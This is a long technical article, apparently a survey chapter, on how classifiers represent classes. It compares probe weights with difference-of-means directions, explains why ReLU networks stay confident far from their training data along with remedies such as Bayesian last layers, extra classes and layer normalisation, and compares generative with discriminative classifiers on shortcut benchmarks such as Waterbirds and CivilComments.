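The first sensor reads s + n and the second reads n, where s is the class, +1 or −1, and n is noise with an average of zero, such as a heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves s, so the best weights are (1, −1), and they classify every example correctly. The two weights are equally large even though the second sensor contains no information about the class. The class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only in the first sensor. A surgeon who used the weights to locate brain activity could cut in the wrong place.

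For two bell-shaped classes with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together within a class, the best weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

The difference of means describes how the classes differ, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ changes its direction to cancel noise. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues use means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and noise that is negatively correlated between the sensors. The best linear classifier then gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, even though the second carries no class information. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) notes that structured noise like this largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the weights point in the same direction as the difference of means.

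Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data recovers the description. In the first example, if n has variance v, that matrix has rows (1 + v, v) and (v, v), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Neuroscientists still use this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to magnetic brain recordings.

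The better direction depends on the task. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, x₁ alone classifies only 84% of examples correctly, while x₁ − x₂ classifies all of them correctly. But the difference of means is better for turning a negative example into a positive one without changing anything else. For example, the negative (−1, 0) has n = 0. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), gives (1, 0), a positive with the same n. Adding the weight vector, (1, −1), gives (0, −1), which is also a positive but has n = −1.

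### Concept directions inside networks

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they look for a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as harmfulness. They run the model on texts with and without the concept. Then they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, and use its weights as the direction, or they can take the difference between the two groups' average activations. If the arithmetic above carries over, the probe should be better at telling the texts apart, and the difference of means should better describe how the activations change when the concept is present. In a language model, the n that a probe's direction includes might be topic or tone.

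Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this in vision networks. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, to measure how the activations changed when only the concept changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the measured change than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the classifier's weights separated the two groups better. This comparison favors the difference of means, because the measured change is also a difference in activations, but it is the appropriate comparison for learning what adding the concept does. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the encoding direction, which carries the concept, from the decoding direction, which detects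 it, and estimates both.

Labels may also determine a probe's direction only loosely. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a trained concept vector in two- and three-dimensional data, and the classification loss stayed fairly low over a considerable range of angles. Two probes with similar accuracy could therefore point in noticeably different directions.

The recent evidence for language models is less direct. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make a language model less harmful, with rewards based on a harmfulness score read from activations. At the same level of usefulness, the model behaved less harmfully when the rewards came from a difference of means, computed on a frozen copy of the original model, than when they came from probes continually updated during training. The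 two methods differ in both the kind of direction and whether it stays fixed, so the comparison does not show how much the difference of means contributed.

Even a carefully chosen single direction may miss part of a concept. In experiments on a vision model, Fel and colleagues removed a concept's direction from the activations, which should prevent a linear probe from detecting the concept. A quadratic classifier could sometimes still detect it, because the activations for inputs with and without the concept had the same mean but still varied in different ways.

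### What pretrained features already contain

A network may represent far more about a class than its output shows. Jacobsen and colleagues' second classifier could predict the class from numbers that the first had ignored, and the penalty on large logits made a network use digit shapes without any new images. Fel and colleagues distinguish between what a network encodes and what it relies on. A network that screens résumés could encode an applicant's gender without using it to decide, and a probe that finds gender in the activations would not show whether the network used it.

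Many classifiers now start from a network already trained on a huge collection of images or text. Such a network did not learn its features just to separate these two classes, so the features may cover much of the interior before anyone supplies a label. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all their networks from scratch to rule out differences in earlier training, so their 32.2% on Waterbirds may be a poor guide to how a pretrained network would do.

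Fel and colleagues tried a harder version of Waterbirds with DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on images without labels. The background matched the kind of bird in every training image, so a classifier that used only the background would have made no mistakes on the training set. They penalized the classifier when its score depended on a direction in the features that represented the background. Accuracy then reached its ceiling even for the worst combination of bird and background, so DINOv2's features must already have distinguished the birds well enough.

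The metamer experiments suggest some caution about how widely this applies, since self-supervised networks and networks trained on larger datasets also treated noise-like images as equivalent to natural ones. Features can distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and still leave out much of what a person would notice about either. The Waterbirds result also needed the penalty, because the labels alone could not rule out classifying by the background.

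## What classifiers say far from the training data

A waterbird on land still resembles the training images in most respects, but an input on the far side of a class may resemble none of them. The grapefruit classifier gave a 5-kilogram object a probability of almost 1 because its logit has a constant slope. A deep network's logits can bend many times, so they might level off or turn back beyond the data. Hein and colleagues proved that in a very common kind of network they almost never do. Later experiments found that networks grew less confident as their inputs grew stranger, but this only appears to contradict the proof.

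### Following a ray outwards

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with units that compute max(0, t), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network amounts to a single weighted sum, and its logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row of weights for each class and a is a list of constants. Each pattern of active units has its own V and a, which apply in one flat-sided region of the input space. A network with finitely many units has finitely many regions. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling do not change this.

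Hein and colleagues take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin along a ray. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From then on the logit of class k is

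f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that tends to 1.

The theorem has one condition, which is that V has no two identical rows in any region. If two classes did have the same row, their logits would stay a fixed distance apart however far the input moved. A network with one input and two hidden units can illustrate both the rule and the exception. Let the lead of the positive logit over the negative one be

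g(x) = max(0, x) − 0.9 max(0, x − 2)

Above x = 2, the log-odds of a positive are 0.1x + 1.8, so the probability is 0.89 at x = 3, 0.94 at x = 10 and 0.99999 at x = 100. The second unit reduces the slope, which only slows the probability's approach to one. Below x = 0, both units are off, the rows are identical, and the probability stays at one half. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant.

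Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier by dividing all its logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 10 lowers the probability at x = 100 to 0.76, but at x = 1,000 it is still 0.99996. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because inputs far enough out pass any threshold.

The theorem does not specify which class wins. Along a ray that starts at a picture of a cat, the classifier could eventually assign a probability near 1 to "truck", because the outermost region has its own V.

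The proof covers units whose graphs consist of straight pieces, but many transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use a smoothed version of ReLU called GELU. A network of GELU units can grow in both directions, although each unit flattens out in one. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network with 64 such units to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, its output grew along a nearly straight line in both directions, because 34 units grew to the right and 30 to the left. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, where the right answer is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. In the remaining one, every unit grew in the same direction, so the output settled to a constant on the opposite side, like g(x) below zero. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions,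 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Extrapolating in a straight line can also be correct. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x|, over a range that includes the corner at zero, extrapolates with almost no error. The correct logit in the bell-curve example is also a straight line.

### Networks that return to even odds

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with an older design, the radial-basis network. Its logits are sums of bumps, one centred on each training example x_l:

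f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

The weight α_kl says how strongly example l counts for class k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every example all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. The theorem says how far is far enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training example, every class gets a probability within ε of 1/K once

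r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class gets between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6.

A radial-basis network loses confidence far from the training data, but how far depends largely on the kernel parameter γ. Two networks with different values of γ can fit the same labels and lose confidence at different distances. A network that has lost confidence also gives a teapot the same even odds as an ambiguous fruit on the boundary.

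### Noise, scaled and searched

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To see what happens in practice, Hein and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes), then recorded the average probability of the top class on various inputs.

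| Trained on | Own test images | Noise | Adversarial noise | Median scaling factor for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 9.9 |

The CIFAR-10 network also gave its top class an average confidence of 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of its ten classes. To make the adversarial noise, Hein and colleagues started from a noise image and used a gradient search to maximize confidence while changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and the results still looked like noise.

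For the last column, Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by a growing factor, as in the theorem, until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10 the median factor was 8.1. Scaling pushed pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers moved them back, 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. A network trained to give low confidence on noise also reached 99.9% confidence, but at a larger median factor of 45.3.

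In every row of the table, however, the networks were less confident about ordinary noise than about their test images. Confidence reached 1.00 only when researchers scaled the noise or searched for the noise that made the networks most confident.

### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, made a general hypothesis out of this fall in confidence. Suppose that a network had to give the same output for every input. The best it could do on the training data is

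f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σ_i loss(f, y_i)

The optimal constant solution, f*, is the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when a model ignores its input. For cross-entropy loss, f* is the share of each class in the training labels, so with ten equally common classes it gives each of them 10%. For squared error, it is the average label. The hypothesis is that a network's predictions move towards f* as its inputs become less like the training data.

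They tested it on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and noisy photographs, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by customers who were not in the training data. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions were to f*. This trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures.

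Some of the drift in the text result may come from how the reviews were selected. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix W and adds a bias b, a list of constants. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that, after training, W mostly responds to the few directions in which the training features vary. For example, suppose that W keeps the first of two features and drops the second. Multiplying by W then turns a familiar input with features (3, 0) into 3, but turns an unfamiliar one with features (1, 2.8), which has almost the same length, into 1. If this happens in layer after layer, the signal from the input shrinks and the biases determine most of the output. In their experiments, the signal in the later layers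 shrank as they rotated digits further or added more noise to photographs. When they replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the biases alone produced an output close to f*.

They also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks trained with very small steps. In deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer's weights respond almost only to a single direction, so features with little component along that direction in any layer lead to a small output. In a variant with a bias in the last layer, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the boundary. The bias therefore matches the best constant guess only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

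The best constant guess can be a confident one. If 1% of the training examples are tumours, f* is a 99% probability of no tumour, so the prediction for a scan unlike any in the training set would drift towards that. Kang and colleagues show how the choice of loss can make this drift useful. They set a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained an image classifier to predict the reward of each choice. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant guess favours abstaining. On four datasets, this classifier abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

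### How both results can hold

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α, so the output cannot shrink towards zero as the input gets longer. For this reason, Kang and colleagues' proof limits inputs to a length of at most 1, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem lets the length grow without limit. Roughly, the top logit's lead depends on the input's length multiplied by how well its direction matches the directions that the weights respond to. Rotating a digit or turning a photograph into a sketch worsens the match and keeps the length about the same. Scaling up an input increases its length without changing the match, so noise that matches poorly and gets modest confidence at first can get high confidence if the scaling factor is large enough.

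Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They point out that softmax outputs cannot diverge, that many networks contain layers that keep activations within bounds, and that in high dimensions a network's output for distant inputs tends to depend on little more than its biases. The point about softmax doesn't resolve the conflict, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax outputs, which tend to 1 because the logits diverge. Normalising layers can't be essential to the drift either, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without them. The remaining explanation, the number of dimensions, fits the account above, since an image can become unusual in thousands of directions and the weights respond strongly to few of them.

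On this account, the drift should fail for any change that improves the match, such as an adversarial one. Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool an MNIST classifier, and the altered digits produced larger features than the originals and predictions further from f*. This happened even though a classifier could easily tell the altered digits from the training data.

The other failure Kang and colleagues report involved no adversary. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards its best constant guess when they blurred the faces. When they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, its features grew larger and it predicted higher and higher ages. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy faces resemble the 5-kilogram object, because they have more of the feature the network relies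 on than any face in the training set. No existing theory predicts which natural changes will act like blur and which like impulse noise, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs.

### Averaging over the last layer's weights

Several groups have tried to change the network so that its confidence must fall far from the data. Standard training keeps one value for each weight. A Bayesian network keeps a distribution of plausible values and averages its predictions over them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. If that layer receives features φ, and its weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) of

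z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Multiplying φ by α multiplies the numerator by α and φᵀΣφ by α², so the square root grows roughly in proportion to α once α is large. The factors of α cancel, so z approaches a finite limit and the probability stays below 1.

How far below depends on the uncertainty about the weights. With a single feature and a mean weight of 2, the formula gives

| Standard deviation of the weight | Probability at φ = 1 | Limit far away |
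|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

More uncertainty lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues pointed out that weight uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, so more data would push the limit back towards 1.

The experiments show the same trade-off. For a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, averaging over the last layer lowered the mean confidence on noise scaled by 100 from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. It also lowered the confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. On noise scaled by 2,000, the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, but that of an MNIST network stayed at 99.9%. Averaging over all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%,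 but classifying the test set then took 21.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

The limit is above even odds because the average logit grows as α and its variance as α². A follow-up by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a random function whose average is zero and whose variance grows as α³. The numerator of z then grows as α and the denominator as α^1.5, so z falls to zero and every class ends up equally likely, however many classes there are. Engineers can add this function to a trained Bayesian network without changing its average logits. The guarantee comes from the function's growth with distance from the origin, where the designers have centred the data, and does not depend on where grapefruits end.

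### Distances, and a class that takes over

A distance-aware network bases its confidence on how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. It resembles a radial-basis network but measures distance between learned features instead of raw pixels. In one simple version, engineers train an ordinary network, fit Gaussians to its features, and reject inputs whose features have low density under those Gaussians.

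Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compared this with a method of their own, which adds an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary extra class does not solve the problem, because its logit grows in a straight line like the rest and may lose the race. They therefore make it depend on the squares of the features G(x):

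logit of the extra class = w · G(x)² + b, with every weight in w positive

Suppose an ordinary class's logit is 5g and the extra class's logit is 0.1g² − 10, where g is the size of the features. At g = 10 the ordinary logit is larger, at 50 against 0, and at g = 100 the extra logit is larger, at 990 against 500. They prove that in a ReLU network, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class has the largest logit far enough out along almost every ray.

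The figures below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each is the share of unfamiliar images that a method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Noise scaled by 10,000 | Average over six other image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Bell curves fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
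| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

Squaring the features removes the errors on scaled noise. It makes no real difference on the other image sets, where both extra-class methods do well because they were trained on 300,000 outlier images that the other two methods lacked. The proof does not establish how far from the training data the extra class starts to dominate, which depends partly on the outlier images.

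Bell curves fitted to the features handled scaled noise perfectly, but in the MNIST experiment they were much worse than the standard network at rejecting images from other datasets, accepting 47.7% of them compared with 10.9%. Measuring distance between features can detect an unusual input only if its features are also unusual. Feather and colleagues built noise-like metamers whose late-stage activations were nearly the same as those of natural images, so a check on those activations would accept them.

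Kristiadi and colleagues tested another related method, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. A Gaussian process is a model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. On far-away noise, the method's mean confidence was 58.6% for MNIST, where averaging over the last layer had failed, and 56.5% for CIFAR-10, where averaging had done better. Unlike last-layer averaging, it requires retraining the network.

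### Normalisation, transformers and language models

Transformers already contain a component that limits this kind of growth. Layer normalisation takes the list of activations z at some point in a network, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If every activation becomes ten times larger, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the result does not change:

(10z − 10 mean) / (10 sd) = (z − mean) / sd

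Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits of such a network stay bounded, so its confidence cannot tend to 1 along a ray. Batch normalisation, a similar technique common in image networks, does not guarantee this, because it keeps activations bounded on the training data but not far from it.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied the same effect in the idealised limit of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network bounds its expected output over all possible inputs, whatever the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The bound depends on how the network is trained, because they also showed that weights which fit the data perfectly can produce arbitrarily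 large outputs even with layer normalisation.

Ziomek and colleagues used small networks in their experiments. In one, they trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in the larger proteins' structural measurements, compared with 31% for networks without it. The researchers caution that a bounded output isn't always right, for example when a linear trend continues beyond the training data. A bound on a classifier's logits may also be too loose to help. If the top logit can lead by at most 10, a two-class network can still reach a confidence of 0.99995.

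A language model also reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so its input can't be multiplied by a number such as 8.1. Strange text is therefore more like a natural shift than like an input moved along a ray, which raises the question of whether language models also drift towards a constant guess.

Some evidence suggests that language models move towards the best constant guess when they are uncertain. For a model that predicts the next token, that guess is the frequency of each token in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that less confident predictions tended to be closer to those frequencies, and it identifies individual neurons that push the output towards or away from them. The finding covers uncertain predictions in general, many of which concern ordinary text, so it doesn't show that unfamiliar text makes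 a model uncertain.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) comes closer to a direct test. Developers usually finetune a language model by training it further on examples of good answers, some of which involve facts the model never learned. When such a model was later asked questions beyond its knowledge, its wrong answers tended to resemble the answers in those unfamiliar examples. Changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know" can therefore change how the model responds to other unfamiliar questions, much as the choice of rewards changed how Kang and colleagues' network responded to unfamiliar images.

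The same paper applies the idea to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model's errors on unfamiliar material could seriously undermine training for factual accuracy. Controlling how the reward model scored such material reduced the damage, and the language model's biographies and plot summaries became more accurate.

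## Generative and discriminative classifiers compared

Layer normalisation, extra classes and averaged weights change how confident a discriminative classifier is far from its data, but they don't give it a description of the class. A generative classifier has such a description, p(x | y), so it looks like the obvious remedy. Statisticians first compared the two approaches to find out which one needs fewer examples.

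### How many examples each one needs

In 1975 Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class. The curves have different means but share a covariance matrix, so the boundary is a straight line, as in logistic regression. Efron assumed that the classes had this shape, in which case each method's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by roughly a constant divided by the number of examples. He compared the constants and found that logistic regression is typically between half and two-thirds as efficient as LDA, so it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to do equally well.

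LDA has this advantage because it also learns from where the inputs lie, which helps it locate the two bell curves. Logistic regression leaves the input density unspecified and learns only from how the labels change with the input. But if the classes are not bell curves, LDA can settle on the wrong line however many examples it gets. Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than necessary makes the most sense then.

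Ng and Jordan studied a cruder generative classifier, naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. A naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary email, and scores a new email by adding up logarithms:

score = log [p(spam) / p(ordinary)] + Σ_i log [p(x_i | spam) / p(x_i | ordinary)]

If each feature x_i only records whether a word is present, this score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Naive Bayes and logistic regression can therefore produce the same set of linear classifiers, but they set the weights differently.

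With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan analysed a version that picks the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes, so naive Bayes, which is also linear, cannot beat it. Naive Bayes can do worse because it counts related evidence twice. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together and each is four times as common in spam as in other email. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of spam by 16, although the pair is one piece of evidence and should multiply them by 4. Logistic regression can give each word a weight of log 2, so that together they multiply the odds by 4.

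With few examples, naive Bayes benefits from estimating each frequency separately. The chance that a frequency estimated from m examples is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). With n features and two classes there are 2n frequencies, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 4n exp(−2ε²m). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 1%, a thousand features require about 2,600 examples of each class, and a million features require only about 4,000. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, and in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

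Even when each estimated frequency is nearly right, the n small errors can add up to a large error in the score. Ng and Jordan's result therefore also requires that a fixed share of the features differ between the classes, so that the score grows with n too. If only ten words in a million mattered, errors in the frequencies of the other words could outweigh the contribution of those ten.

These results suggest that naive Bayes should do better with small training sets and logistic regression with large ones. Ng and Jordan found this pattern in most of 15 datasets. The exceptions were mainly small datasets on which logistic regression never matched the accuracy of naive Bayes.

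Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and added LDA with a full covariance matrix, which allows features to be correlated within a class. On the eight datasets with continuous features, this version of LDA beat logistic regression when examples were scarce and roughly matched it when they were plentiful. Some of logistic regression's lead over naive Bayes with plentiful examples therefore came from naive Bayes ignoring these correlations. Xue and Titterington concluded that no general rule favours either approach, and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in the model of p(y | x) or of p(x, y).

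Ng and Jordan's proof covers two classes and a logistic regression that directly minimises its mistakes, which is impractical. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended it to many classes and to training with the usual logistic loss. The contrast between log n and n still holds if we also assume that some linear classifier comes close to the lowest possible loss. They also trained both classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 features from seven pretrained vision models. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 comparisons, but the pattern of two regimes appeared in only about half of them. These results are compatible because a classifier can approach its limit quickly and still be less accurate if that limit is poor.

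### Turning a generator into a classifier

Naive Bayes treats an email as a bag of unrelated words, so it describes spam poorly. Current language models and image generators describe their data far better, and both can be used as classifiers.

For a language model, engineers add a special token for each class and put the right one at the start of every training text. The model then learns to predict each word from the class and the words before it:

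log p(x | y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, ..., x_{i−1}, y)

To classify a new text, the generative classifier runs the model once with each class token, multiplies the probability of the text under each class by that class's prior, and chooses the class with the highest result.

An image generator usually works by diffusion, which means that it learns to remove noise. During training, engineers mix an image x with random noise ε,

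x_t = √a_t x + √(1 − a_t) ε

where a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level t rises. The network receives x_t and the class, and has to predict ε. With suitable weights for the noise levels, its average squared error gives an upper bound on −log p(x | y), apart from a constant. A lower error therefore serves as a sign of a higher probability. To classify a photograph of a duck, engineers add noise to it many times and have the network predict the noise, first with the label "waterbird" and then with "landbird". The label that leads to the smaller average error wins.

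A generator trained on captioned images can classify images without training on the task by using class names as captions, as *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) explains. But the network has to run several times for every candidate class. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) measured the computation needed to sort images into 100 ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 needed about 4 billion arithmetic operations per image and got 91.9% right. A diffusion classifier needed about 415 trillion and got 90.3%. Their own classifier, built on a model that generates a coarse image first and then adds detail, needed 4.6 trillion and got 89.3%.

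### Five tests with misleading features

Li, Kumar and Pathak expected generative classifiers to resist shortcuts, since a network that has to model the whole photograph cannot stop once it has learned the background. They trained diffusion classifiers on four image benchmarks and a language model on one collection of online comments. Each benchmark has an ordinary test, which resembles the training data, and a hard one:

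- Waterbirds uses the worst combination of bird and background.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond and uses the worst combination of hair colour and gender, because few of the blond people in it are men.
- Camelyon asks whether tissue contains a tumour and uses slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.
- FMoW classifies satellite images and uses later images from the worst region.
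- CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic and uses the worst group of comments, defined partly by the people they mention.

The baselines for the generative classifiers were standard discriminative training and three remedies for shortcuts. Two of the remedies give more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong, and the third balances the classes. The percentages below are accuracies.

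| Benchmark | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, standard | Hard test, best remedy | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

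The generative classifiers came first on all five hard tests, though on CelebA they beat class balancing by only half a point. On CivilComments they lost almost 11 points on ordinary comments. Every network started from random weights. The researchers chose settings by ordinary accuracy because developers rarely know in advance how their data will change.

Li and colleagues also plotted hard accuracy against ordinary accuracy for many networks. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, so their hard accuracy was about what their higher ordinary accuracy would predict. They were above the line on CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon. The increase from 32.2% to 79.4% on Waterbirds is therefore weaker evidence of a special resistance to shortcuts than the smaller gain on CivilComments.

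### Why the generative classifiers did better

Fading gradients are part of the explanation. On CivilComments, the discriminative network's gradients soon vanished for examples that the shortcut classified correctly. The generative network's gradients stayed about as large for these examples as for the others, because the network could always predict the words of a comment a little better.

Model size does not explain the result. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the discriminative network was larger than the generative one.

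Pretraining explains some of the gain. The diffusion models worked on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression fitted only to each benchmark's own images, hard accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds. They conclude that the pretrained network gave no consistent advantage, although it accounted for more than a third of the gain on Waterbirds.

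The most revealing test moved the class token from the start of each comment to the end. The network then learned to predict the comment without knowing its class, and the class from the comment. In terms of probability, the two arrangements model the same thing:

log p(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y)

But with the class token at the end, accuracy was 91.7% on ordinary comments and 35.4% on the worst group, almost the same as for a purely discriminative version of the network. With the token at the start, the figures were 79.8% and 61.4%. Modelling the whole input therefore helped the worst group only when the network had to predict the input from the class, which prevented it from inferring the class from a few convenient words.

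### When each approach wins

Li and colleagues used an artificial problem to study when the generative approach helps. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature is normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ, a shortcut feature agrees with y 90% of the time, and 1,024 more features are pure noise. With σ = 0.15, the core feature is enough to classify nearly every example. LDA, the generative classifier, almost ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative one, relied on the shortcut until it had seen thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary examples and on those where the shortcut disagreed with the label.

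The formula for LDA's weights, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), shows why. The features are independent within each class, so each weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its class means are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, which gives a weight of 1.6/0.36 = 4.4. The core feature's weight is 2/σ², which is 89 when σ is 0.15 but only 5.6 when σ is 0.6. LDA gives more weight to features that vary less within a class, and these need not be the ones people care about.

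With unlimited data and σ = 0.6, LDA would correctly classify 96.2% of all examples and 63% of those where the shortcut misleads. Logistic regression would correctly classify 97.5% and 84%. LDA does worse because it fits a bell curve to a feature that has only two values, and so gives that feature twice the weight it should have. With σ = 0.15 and few examples, logistic regression has the larger problem. Many lines then separate the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin, which the shortcut and the noise both help to widen.

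With 32 training examples, LDA usually did better on both tests when the noise was strong, and logistic regression did better on both when the noise was weak. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression often did better on ordinary examples and LDA on the misleading ones. Li and colleagues matched each of their five benchmarks to one of these patterns after seeing the results, so the match doesn't show that anyone could predict which classifier would do better on a new dataset.

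### More evidence from text and images

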